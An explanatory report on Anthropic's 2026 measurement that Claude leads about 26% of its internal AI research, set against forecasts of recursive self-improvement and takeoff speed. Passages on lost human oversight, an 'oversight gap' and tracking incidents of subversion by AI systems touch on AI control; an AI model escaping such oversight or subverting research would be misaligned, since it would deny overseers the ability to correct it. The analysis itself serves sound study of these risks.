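# What Anthropic's 2026 research automation figures mean for forecasts of recursive self-improvement

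## The ideas behind the forecasts: automation, acceleration and takeoff

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's own AI research and development, up from 1% or less in late winter. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which was meant to give the public a view of work that is otherwise private. People were involved in all of the measured work, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Forecasters still cared about the figure because an AI that does more of the work of building its successor may bring that successor sooner, and the one after it sooner still.

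### The work of AI research

AI companies learn how to improve their models mostly by experiment. Researchers first pick a question, such as whether a model learns mathematics faster if it sees worked solutions early in training. They design a test, perhaps comparing two small models that differ only in the order of their training data. Then they write the code, prepare the datasets and start the training run, in which computers adjust a model's internal numbers until its output improves. Large runs use many machines and can go wrong halfway, so people watch them and step in when needed. Finally, researchers judge whether the difference is real and whether it would hold in a bigger model, and they decide what to try next.

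Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide this work into four stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments (in which they include writing the code), running them, and analysing the results. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, sort much the same tasks by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, set priorities and interpret unexpected results, while research engineers write code, fix bugs and keep experiments from crashing.

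Automation has gone further in the engineers' work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by June 2026 Claude could match or beat skilled people at running an experiment that someone else had specified well, but remained far behind them in choosing goals. Researchers call the missing skill "research taste", which means knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

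Researchers define AI research and development differently. Chan and colleagues include safety and security research. Toner and colleagues count only work that improves capabilities, including the design of better chips where it serves that end. A percentage of "AI research and development" therefore means little unless the reader knows what its author counted.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design and build their own successors, each better at this work than the last. The idea dates back at least to the mid-1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that the first machine more intelligent than people would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.

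In partial recursive self-improvement, people set the direction and judge the results, and AI does a growing share of the work in between. Something like this already happens at the leading companies. In the full form, AI also sets the direction and judges the results, and the pace depends on how much computing power ("compute") the AI systems have and how efficiently they use it. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the full form had not arrived and was not inevitable, and that the evidence pointed towards a future where AI did much of the development and people still chose the research directions.

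The degree of automation matters because it affects human control. Toner and colleagues give two reasons to worry about automated AI research, both of which grow stronger as automation increases. They argue that people understand less of a process they no longer carry out, and that faster progress leaves them less time to notice trouble and act. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), treats full automation without human oversight as something to avoid, given how uncertain researchers still are about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend.

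Forecasters usually say the partial form ends at the full automation of AI research, roughly the point at which removing the human researchers would barely slow progress, but some define full automation much more strictly than others. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, require AI that could replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. A company with 1,000 researchers would then have 30,000 AI researchers. An AI that could only keep the company's research going at its old pace without human researchers would fall far short of that standard, though it would satisfy a looser definition.

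### The software feedback loop

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) divides AI progress into two sources. Developers can use more computing power, by buying more chips or better ones, or they can improve the software. Software here means nearly everything except the chips, including the model's structure, the training method, the data and the tools around the finished system. Software gains can be large. In 2017, the best image-recognition programs needed one eighteenth of the computing power that the best programs of 2012 needed for the same results.

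New chips have to come out of factories, which puts a physical limit on how fast the first source can grow. Better software can run on the machines a company already has. Hence the idea of a software feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, with no need for more chips:

1. A company has an AI that can do AI research, and runs many copies of it on its existing chips.
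2. The copies find improvements, such as a cheaper way to train or a better selection of data.
3. The company uses the improvements to build a more capable model, or to run an equally capable one at lower cost.
4. The same chips now support more research labour, or research labour of higher quality, and the copies go back to looking for improvements.

Several things could slow the loop. Researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so each further gain takes more effort. Experiments need computing power, and a thousand researchers sharing the chips of a hundred would spend a lot of time waiting. Training a new generation of model can also take months, however quickly researchers come up with the idea. Eth and Davidson take the last two obstacles seriously but doubt that they would stop the loop, since more efficient algorithms have in the past also reduced the computing power needed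 for experiments and training runs. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are more skeptical and doubt that such a loop would improve software efficiency much more than tenfold.

Davidson and Houlden distinguish the claim that research would speed up as soon as automated researchers started work from the claim that it would keep accelerating afterwards. They are right to separate the two, because the first could be true without the second. If discoveries get harder faster than the researchers get better, a laboratory could jump to several times its old pace and then slow down year by year, even with the feedback loop still operating. Forecasters disagree about whether compounding gains would outpace the growing difficulty.

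### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI moves from roughly human research ability to far beyond it. It differs from a timeline, which is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level. Two people can agree that AI will automate its own research in 2028 but disagree about how capable it will be in 2030.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the classic definition of takeoff as the transition from artificial general intelligence (AI about as able as a person across the board) to superintelligence. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, finds both end points hard to pin down. People who expect general intelligence very soon often mean a mild version of it, so they count a longer takeoff than someone with a stricter definition would. She prefers to measure how much AI would speed up the development of physical technology. Her measure is how many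 years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft would make in each calendar year if AI did all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers.

On the fast view, the software feedback loop produces vastly superhuman AI within months, and that AI then develops technologies that would have taken people centuries. On what Cotra calls the slow view, the feedback loop has to include chip factories and the rest of the physical supply chain before it gets going, and the world changes beyond recognition over years. Many people who are not very worried about AI expect no takeoff. They think automated research will speed up progress modestly, or just keep it from stalling.

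Davidson and Houlden instead measure takeoff inside AI, by how many years of recent AI progress happen in a single year. They estimate a chance of about 60% that the software feedback loop fits more than three years of progress into one, and about 20% that it fits more than ten. These figures are conservative because they hold the number of chips constant, but Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and caution readers against trusting the exact numbers. The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in 2025, is more aggressive. Its median forecast is eight months between an AI that codes better than any person and one that far surpasses the best human AI researchers.

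### Three quantities that do not fix one another

People often confuse three quantities when they use current measurements to argue about takeoff. The share of work is how much of the research AI does. The research speed-up is how many times faster the research goes because of that help. The speed-up factor is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in some stated earlier period. The second can't be inferred from the first alone, or the third from the second. If AI does half the work at a laboratory, the research doesn't necessarily go twice as fast, and even if it does, the laboratory's models don't necessarily improve at twice the rate.

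The gap between share and speed has a standard formula, Amdahl's law, which comes from computer science:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time spent on tasks that now go faster, s is how many times faster they go, and 1 − p is the share spent on tasks that take as long as before. Suppose an archive wants to put a collection of old letters online, which takes 60 hours of photography and 40 hours of reading and cataloguing. A new camera makes the photography ten times as fast, so p is 0.6 and s is 10. Photography now takes 6 hours and cataloguing still takes 40, so the whole job takes 46 hours instead of 100, a speed-up of about 2.2. If photography took no time at all, the speed-up would still be only 2.5, because the 40 hours of cataloguing would remain.

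The formula needs the share of time that photography used to take, before the new camera arrived. With the camera in place, photography fills only 6 of the 46 hours, or 13%, and putting that share into the formula would suggest that the camera had barely helped. It is also possible to overestimate the benefit. Since taking a photograph now takes almost no effort, the archive may start to photograph every envelope as well, which would raise the camera's share of the activity without getting any letters to the public sooner.

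Much the same happens with computer code. In October 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people produce a lot of very low-value code with little effort. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company said that figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. As code became quicker to write at Anthropic, human review became the new bottleneck, corresponding to the unchanged term in Amdahl's formula.

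The next step, from faster researchers to faster AI progress, loses more of the gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from April 2026, considers a case its author thought very unlikely, in which AI help is worth as much to Anthropic as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which does not increase when employees work faster. The author's rough formula for research speed is labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45, so four times the labour with the same compute makes research about 2.15 times as fast. But on the author's estimate, research into better methods accounts for only about two thirds of AI progress. The remaining third comes from larger training runs, which go no faster than before. Overall AI progress is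 therefore roughly 1.75 times as fast (two thirds of 2.15, plus one third).

On these assumptions, employees working four times as fast would speed up model progress by a factor of about 1.75, and doubling the pace of progress would require them to work about 5.3 times as fast. The assumptions are uncertain, however. The author considers exponents of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, and also the reverse, which gives a range of about 1.3 to 2.1. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software instead of two thirds, which would lower the 1.75 to about 1.6.

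Faster progress does not prove that AI research has been automated, either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on its combined index of benchmarks began rising 90% faster in April 2024. That roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with the laboratories' growing use of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. A new training method can speed up progress whether people or AI devised it, and so can a larger budget for chips. An estimate of the speed-up factor therefore needs a separate judgement about its cause. In November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, but its researchers had to argue separately that much of the gain came from AI's own help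 (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed list of tasks, but the tasks that research requires may change. Toner and colleagues found that people at their workshop talked past one another because they had different pictures of what happens as automation spreads. In the first, a few tasks resist automation and limit the pace of everything else. In the second, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so research speeds up a great deal and people remain central to it. In the third, AI overcomes each bottleneck soon after it appears, and productivity rises tenfold, then a hundredfold and more. The fourth starts like the third, but discoveries run out and capabilities level off, even though AI does ever more of the research.

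A rising share of automated work is compatible with all four, at least for a while. Those who expect fast progress think each newly automated task helps automate the next. Those who expect slow progress reply that the first tasks to be automated were unusually easy to describe and check, and that getting through them quickly only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

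## January to early September 2026: what was expected and what could be measured

At the start of 2026, outsiders knew little about how much AI companies had automated their own research, and they disagreed about what better data would show. In workshop findings published in January, Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle the disagreement, because people on both sides could explain away evidence against their views. For example, if a model struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress sees a lack of general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress blames the software that connects the model to the computer and predicts a jump in performance once engineers fix it.

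The most telling evidence may also come late. Toner and colleagues divide AI research into levels, from software engineering, through running experiments and then proposing them, to setting a laboratory's priorities. AI has to reach the top level before research can do without people, but there may be few signs of progress there until shortly before it happens, and they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. Information from inside the companies would help, though the companies choose what to release and may favour figures that attract investors. The workshop report lists several kinds of information as especially valuable, including the size and difficulty of the tasks that staff hand over to AI. Anthropic's Automation Index measured roughly this in September.

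In March, Chan and colleagues, most of them from the research organisation GovAI, proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. They argued that benchmarks mostly test software engineering, and that hardly anyone collects data on the consequences of automation, such as how often an AI's mistakes get past human review. Some of their metrics would show how far automation has gone in practice: how researchers spend their time, how many a company employs, how it divides its computing power, and how much of its research budget goes on capital instead of staff. Others concern what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. These include the use of AI in high-stakes decisions and incidents of subversion by AI systems.

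Chan and colleagues don't think any single metric is enough. Using AI for more high-stakes decisions might be harmless, but it would be worrying if the company were also finding more defects in the AI's work. They consider headcount, the division of computing power and the capital share relatively easy for a company to track. Anthropic's June report on its own automation includes none of the three.

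### Where full automation begins

According to Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, changing the definition of full automation can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. She counts AI research as fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its technical progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%, a threshold she admits is arbitrary.

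She uses the same thought experiment to define three milestones. AI reaches "adequacy" when it could make some progress without people, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would slow research more than removing the people. It reaches "supremacy" when research would go faster without the people, as in chess, where a human partner now only adds expense. Her definition of full automation puts it somewhat beyond parity. She applies the three milestones to both AI research and AI production, which covers the chips, factories and power plants, for a total of six.

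Cotra uses farming to show that an industry can depend on machines that cannot run it alone. She guesses that yields would fall by well over 90% without machinery, but they would fall by 100% without people, because nobody has built tractors and harvesters that can run a farm unaided. Farming has therefore not reached even her milestone of adequacy. Similarly, an AI company could depend on AI for nearly all its code while its AI remained unable to do research alone, so the share of work that AI does is a poor guide to how close a company is to any of her milestones.

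In April, Cotra thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy, because agents left to themselves would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She wasn't sure, and she pointed out that people might not notice when it did, since no company would hand its research to an AI that could barely manage it. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year.

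### Code, surveys and small experiments

Anthropic published the most detailed figures of the period in June. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Code per engineer was flat for four years, then began an eightfold rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it.

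What does eight times the code mean for research? Kwa (2026) tried to work this out in July, in an analysis that he presented as his own opinion and with which others at METR disagreed. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI had not helped with the other half at all. In the simplest economic model, a researcher's total output then rises by the increase in code raised to the power of coding's old share of time:

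researcher speed-up = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa's estimate of the total speed-up stays between about 2.75 and 3.1 whether or not extra code can easily make up for a shortage of other work. If it can't, researchers with fast coding tools will move their time to the other tasks, so each hour of coding must yield about 23 times as much to explain the eightfold rise in code. If it can, they will spend nearly all their time coding, and each hour need only yield about four times as much.

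But he also had to assume that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be, and there are good reasons to doubt that. AI may take more lines to do the same job. In an experiment METR ran with open-source developers in early 2025, they wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. If the figure at Anthropic were 1.83, roughly the middle of that range, the eightfold increase would fall to 4.4-fold and the researcher speed-up to about 2. Some of the extra code may also be of little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a program that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. Some people may also write more code because it has become fun.

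Kwa doubted that wordiness explained most of the increase, because AI was already writing most of the code at the end of 2025 and output per person more than tripled over the next two quarters. His central estimate was that researchers got 2.5 times as much done. Under Redwood Research's formula and weights, that would make research about 1.7 times as fast and AI progress about 1.4 times as fast. Code volume is a weak proxy for AI progress because so much of the increase is lost in these conversions, and each conversion relies on a guess.

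Anthropic's staff reported larger gains. In March the company polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, as with no AI. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compares this with a median of two times for an earlier model in February. Todd, who wrote it, found the growth rapid but doubted that the gains were as large as reported, and Anthropic also thought the true gain was somewhat lower. People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. Developers in METR's experiment believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, partly because they had little practice with it.

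Asking people how much longer their current work would take without AI has another problem. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, argues in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) that people have moved to tasks where AI helps most, including some they would never have attempted before, so even an honest answer will be too high. The March poll tried to avoid this by asking about the kinds of projects that staff would have worked on anyway. Greenblatt would prefer to ask people how much faster they would need to work without AI tools to be willing to give them up. At the start of April, his own answer for engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI was a factor of about 1.6.

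Anthropic's February risk report had already used a staff survey to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* strongly criticized the survey. The key question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the tools around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% had to choose the same answer.

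Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think the company had pressured anyone, but following up only with the people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result toward lower risk.

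METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but did so because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had reported the model automating a key field of research. It would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. METR also objected that Anthropic had treated the absence of full automation as enough to call the risk low. Research might still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people only chose the direction. This objection matters more for forecasts than the faults in the survey, which a better questionnaire could fix.

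### Testing research judgment

The June figures are more convincing on how well Claude carries out research that someone else has defined. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to speed the code up without changing what the code does. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These multiples depend on how inefficient the original code was, so they are weak evidence of the speed of real training runs, but the comparison between models is fair.

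Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an AI safety problem, which was to find out how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work. However, people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

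In both experiments Claude could check its progress against a score. Researchers usually have no such score when deciding what to try next, and Anthropic's evidence on those decisions comes from a clever comparison that is easy to misread. The company reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked out 129 moments when the researcher had gone off on a detour. It then showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each to propose the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

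Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, won 64%. Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher could have done better, so these results do not show that Mythos Preview is a better judge of research than Anthropic's researchers. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Anthropic did not report how often its researchers could have done better. If they could have done better in one of every ten decisions and made strong moves in the other nine, a model that won 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second would beat them about a quarter of the time.

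The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because the models were tested on the same kind of difficult moment and assessed by the same kind of judge. But the rise amounts to about 17 of the 129 cases, and the comparison didn't involve carrying out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to predict their results. Anthropic called the result an early signal, which seems about right.

### The forecasts on record

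None of this measured how much AI was speeding up its own progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, but attributed it to reasoning models. Anthropic wrote the same month that AI fell well short of doubling the pace of the company's progress, and that it helped mostly with engineering and less with research judgment. Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as it was then seeing. Greenblatt objected that, taking the staff survey literally, this would mean a gain of about fortyfold, and he thought about fivefold would be enough.

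In April, Greenblatt estimated that AI made engineering about 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026 as a whole.

Others had published dates instead of speeds. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt disputed this prediction in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. OpenAI's stated goal was an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Introducing AI 2027* lays out a scenario in which AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, and coding agents begin to speed up AI research substantially in 2027. In the scenario, AI passes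 the human level around the middle of 2027 and superintelligence follows by early 2028.

This schedule understates the uncertainty in the forecasts behind it. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2027 if he extrapolated the length of tasks that AI could complete, and 2028 if he started from a benchmark of AI research. A revision of the extrapolation in May 2025 moved the 2027 date to 2029, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2052.

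In early 2026 these forecasters moved their dates earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast when there would be an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's shifted by a similar amount. Kokotajlo now estimated that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling every four months, rather than every five and a half. Opus 4.6 had also impressed him enough that he now thought an Automated Coder would need to handle tasks that take a person one year, not three.

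Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He explains in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that he had seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years, provided the AI could easily check its own work. He still thought that AI had poor taste and judgment in many fields and that these were improving more slowly. His definition of full automation is stricter than Cotra's because it requires that firing all the humans would slow research by only about 5%. Their forecasts are easier to compare for parity in AI research, where her median was early 2030 and his was early 2031.

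Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in mid-August, the last update before Anthropic released its Automation Index. Their dates had moved only slightly earlier, but they now preferred a method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers, because nobody could say how long a task an Automated Coder would have to complete. They subtracted one from the speed-up factor to get the gain, estimated how quickly the gain was doubling, and extended the trend to the level they expected of an Automated Coder.

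Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, recorded in November what these August forecasts had implied. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. His forecast also implied a less than 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. In November, by the group's calculation, METR's findings implied a speed-up of 1.7 times.

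## 17 September 2026: how Anthropic arrived at 26%

A month after Kokotajlo and Lifland's August update, Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, a direct measure of how much of its research Claude was doing. In the same report, Anthropic measured how closely it oversees its AI agents and how much of its computing power goes to safety research.

*Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a summary for Korean software developers, contrasts these measurements with benchmarks, which test what a finished model can do. Anthropic wanted to measure how it makes its models and to offer other companies a method they could copy. The report was written by Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of the Anthropic Institute, the company's in-house group on AI's effects on society. Outside experts looked for weaknesses in the proposals at a workshop. In the same month, Anthropic's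 chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI, which would be hard to check without a way to measure what happens inside the companies. Anthropic expects its figures to change if such coordination happens.

### A scale for who does the work

Anthropic took its scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), published three months earlier. In it, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho object that forecasters extend trends in whatever is easiest to measure, such as computing power or the length of software tasks that AI can complete. An AI that can retrain a small language model may still be unable to run five projects at once in a million lines of code, with no clear test of success.

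Anthropic wanted a list of everything AI researchers do, like the lists economists use to study automation in other fields. O\*NET, the standard American database, breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks, but its entries are too broad. The first task listed for computer research scientists is to analyse problems involving hardware and software, which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

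Epoch AI's own list has more than sixty tasks in six categories, which follow the research cycle. The category for running things, for example, includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of machines healthy and keeping the public service reliable. Epoch split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. It also divided tasks that need research taste more finely, because people disagree most about those. Epoch then rated each task from 0 to 5, based on how much it thought current AI automated the task. These ratings became the automation levels AL0 to AL5 in Anthropic's index.

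| Level | Name | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | Nothing | All the work |
| AL1 | Marginal | Looks up the odd fact or polishes a write-up | Work much as they would without it |
| AL2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Do most of the steering and review everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | Completes large portions under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
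| AL4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the result |
| AL5 | Autonomous | Completes the whole task | Little or nothing |

Anthropic's example is a broken data pipeline, the chain of programs that gathers and cleans the data a model learns from. Under Epoch AI's definitions, the repair is at AL3 if an engineer decides where to look, has Claude search the logs and write a patch, chooses between the possible causes and combines the results. It is at AL4 if the engineer only tells Claude that the pipeline is broken and asks for a fix. Claude then finds the cause, changes the code and tests it, and the engineer checks the result, perhaps sends it back once, and approves it. At AL5, Claude notices the fault, repairs it and restarts the pipeline without anyone asking or approving.

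Anthropic's June report describes a real repair that looks like AL4. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours and would normally take two to three days.

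The boundary between AL4 and AL5 is less clear than the one between AL3 and AL4. Epoch AI's top level allows a little human involvement. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, describes AL5 in Anthropic's index as work with no human intervention. On that stricter reading, AL4 includes both work where an engineer reads every line of Claude's repair and work where an engineer glances at a summary and clicks "approve". Supervision could decrease a lot without changing the level.

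### From 15,000 tasks to one percentage

Anthropic sampled 20% of the staff in the relevant departments each week in July 2026 to find out what its researchers do. A Claude agent extracted about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other internal documents.

Anthropic then sorted the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 categories. IT之家 reports that 378 of them are at the finest level, which leaves 164 broader ones. The finest categories cover about 40 sampled tasks each on average, and there are about six times as many of them as tasks on Epoch AI's list. Anthropic's list also had a better basis, since Epoch AI had relied on published work and brainstorming.

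Anthropic froze the categories once they were complete, so a higher AI-led share should mean that people have handed more of the same work to Claude. Government statisticians measure inflation in a similar way, pricing the same basket of goods every month so that a change in the total reflects a change in prices.

One Claude agent gathered evidence of how people at Anthropic did each kind of work and how much of it they left to AI. A separate Claude model, the judge, then assigned an automation level. Separating the steps gives some protection against an agent that settles on an answer early and looks only for support, but none against missing evidence, because the judge can use only what the first agent found.

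Combining many ratings into one percentage also requires deciding how much each category counts. Suppose a laboratory has only two categories of work. One consists of 90 small repairs, all led by AI, that would each take a person an hour. The other consists of ten decisions about what to train next, all led by people, that each take nine hours. AI leads 90% of the tasks but only 50% of the categories. It also leads 50% of the work if the laboratory weights tasks by the hours people would need, and it might lead almost none if the laboratory weights them by the computing power that depends on them. Readers cannot tell from the 26% figure alone which kind of average Anthropic used, and another company could get a very different figure from identical work by choosing other weights.

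The February figure is also uncertain because Anthropic measured it with a list of tasks drawn from July's work. Some of those tasks, such as managing large groups of agents, may hardly have existed in February, and some of February's work may have disappeared by July because Claude had made it unnecessary. If Claude had taken that work over completely, leaving it out could make the rise look smaller than it was. Older records may also contain less detail about what Claude did, which would lower the February ratings and make the rise look larger. Because the February share is below 1%, these errors would have to be large to cast doubt on whether the share rose, but the exact size of the rise is less certain than the August level.

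### What the percentages mean

In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the measured work, compared with less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so between 64% and 74% was at exactly AL3, which is collaboration under close human direction. This was by far the most common way of working at Anthropic, although the AI-led share made the headlines. Less than 10% of the work was below AL3.

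The second figure, 90%, refers to AL3, where AI completes large portions of the task but people still make the decisions and put the pieces together. It therefore doesn't mean that AI does 90% of the work. The description "90% AI-assisted", which people sometimes use, is too weak, because "assists" is the name of AL2, where a person does most of the steering and AI helps with parts of the task.

The 26% can similarly be misread as Claude's share of the labour. The headline of Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, sensibly puts "leads" in quotation marks, because the word has a technical meaning here. Claude did most of the labour on the AI-led tasks, large portions of it on the AL3 tasks, and some on the rest, so its overall share may well have been higher than 26%. Its share of the decisions may have been lower, since people approved the results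 even at AL4.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months looks like a sudden change in how the company works partly because the figure counts only the work above a cut-off. If almost everyone in a class scored just below the pass mark, a modest improvement in teaching could lift the pass rate from 1% to 26% while raising the average score much less.

The August figures allow a rough estimate of how far the average moved, assuming that the true degree of automation varies across tasks along a bell curve and that the judge rounds each task to the nearest level. If 26% of the work is above 3.5 and 90% is above 2.5, the average is about 3.2 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about half a level. For less than 1% to have been above 3.5 in February, with the same spread, the average must have been below about 2.3. On these assumptions, the typical task moved up by roughly nine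 tenths of a level, or a little more, in six months. That is a large change, roughly from AI helping with parts of a task to AI doing large portions of it, but it is easier to picture than a 26-fold increase.

The levels also describe who did the work, not how well it went. According to Anthropic's June report, Claude succeeded without needing correction in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended problems in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In about a quarter of those sessions, Claude still needed correction or its work fell short. Such sessions can still count as AL4, because the definition includes a supervisor who corrects the course.

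### How far people agreed with the judge

Anthropic checked the judge's ratings against its staff's. The judge and the staff chose the same level 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Pairs of employees chose the same level only 35% of the time.

Employees agreed more with the model than with one another, which could happen if the model were accurate and employees made different mistakes. Suppose the model always picks the right level, each employee picks it 59% of the time, and employees who get it wrong never make the same mistake. Two employees would then agree only when both were right, in 0.59 × 0.59, or about 35%, of cases. This matches the published agreement rates of 59% between employees and the model and 35% between employees. Real employees would sometimes make the same mistake, so the match is partly luck, but the example shows that low agreement among employees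 is compatible with an accurate model.

The arithmetic is the same if "right" means only "what a typical employee would say". If most of Anthropic's staff overrated Claude's part in their work, a judge that overrated it in the same way would match their answers just as often. In its May review of the company's earlier staff survey, METR warned that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to questions about AI's help. The employees had an easier task this time, though. Someone who has just repaired a pipeline has a fair idea of who found the fault and who wrote the patch. Estimating how long the repair would have taken without AI is harder, because they have to imagine doing it that way.

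The 97% is less impressive than it looks. If the check had used work with the same mix of levels as August's, a judge that always answered AL3 would have been within one level of the right answer for more than 90% of that work.

However, staff ratings seem to have been more spread out than the August figures. Two people assigning levels at random in the August proportions would agree nearly half the time, because so much of the work is at AL3. Anthropic's employees agreed 35% of the time. Either Anthropic gave them a more varied set of tasks, which would make the judge's 97% a better result, or they spread their ratings more widely than the judge did. In the second case, their ratings might have produced an AI-led share quite different from 26%.

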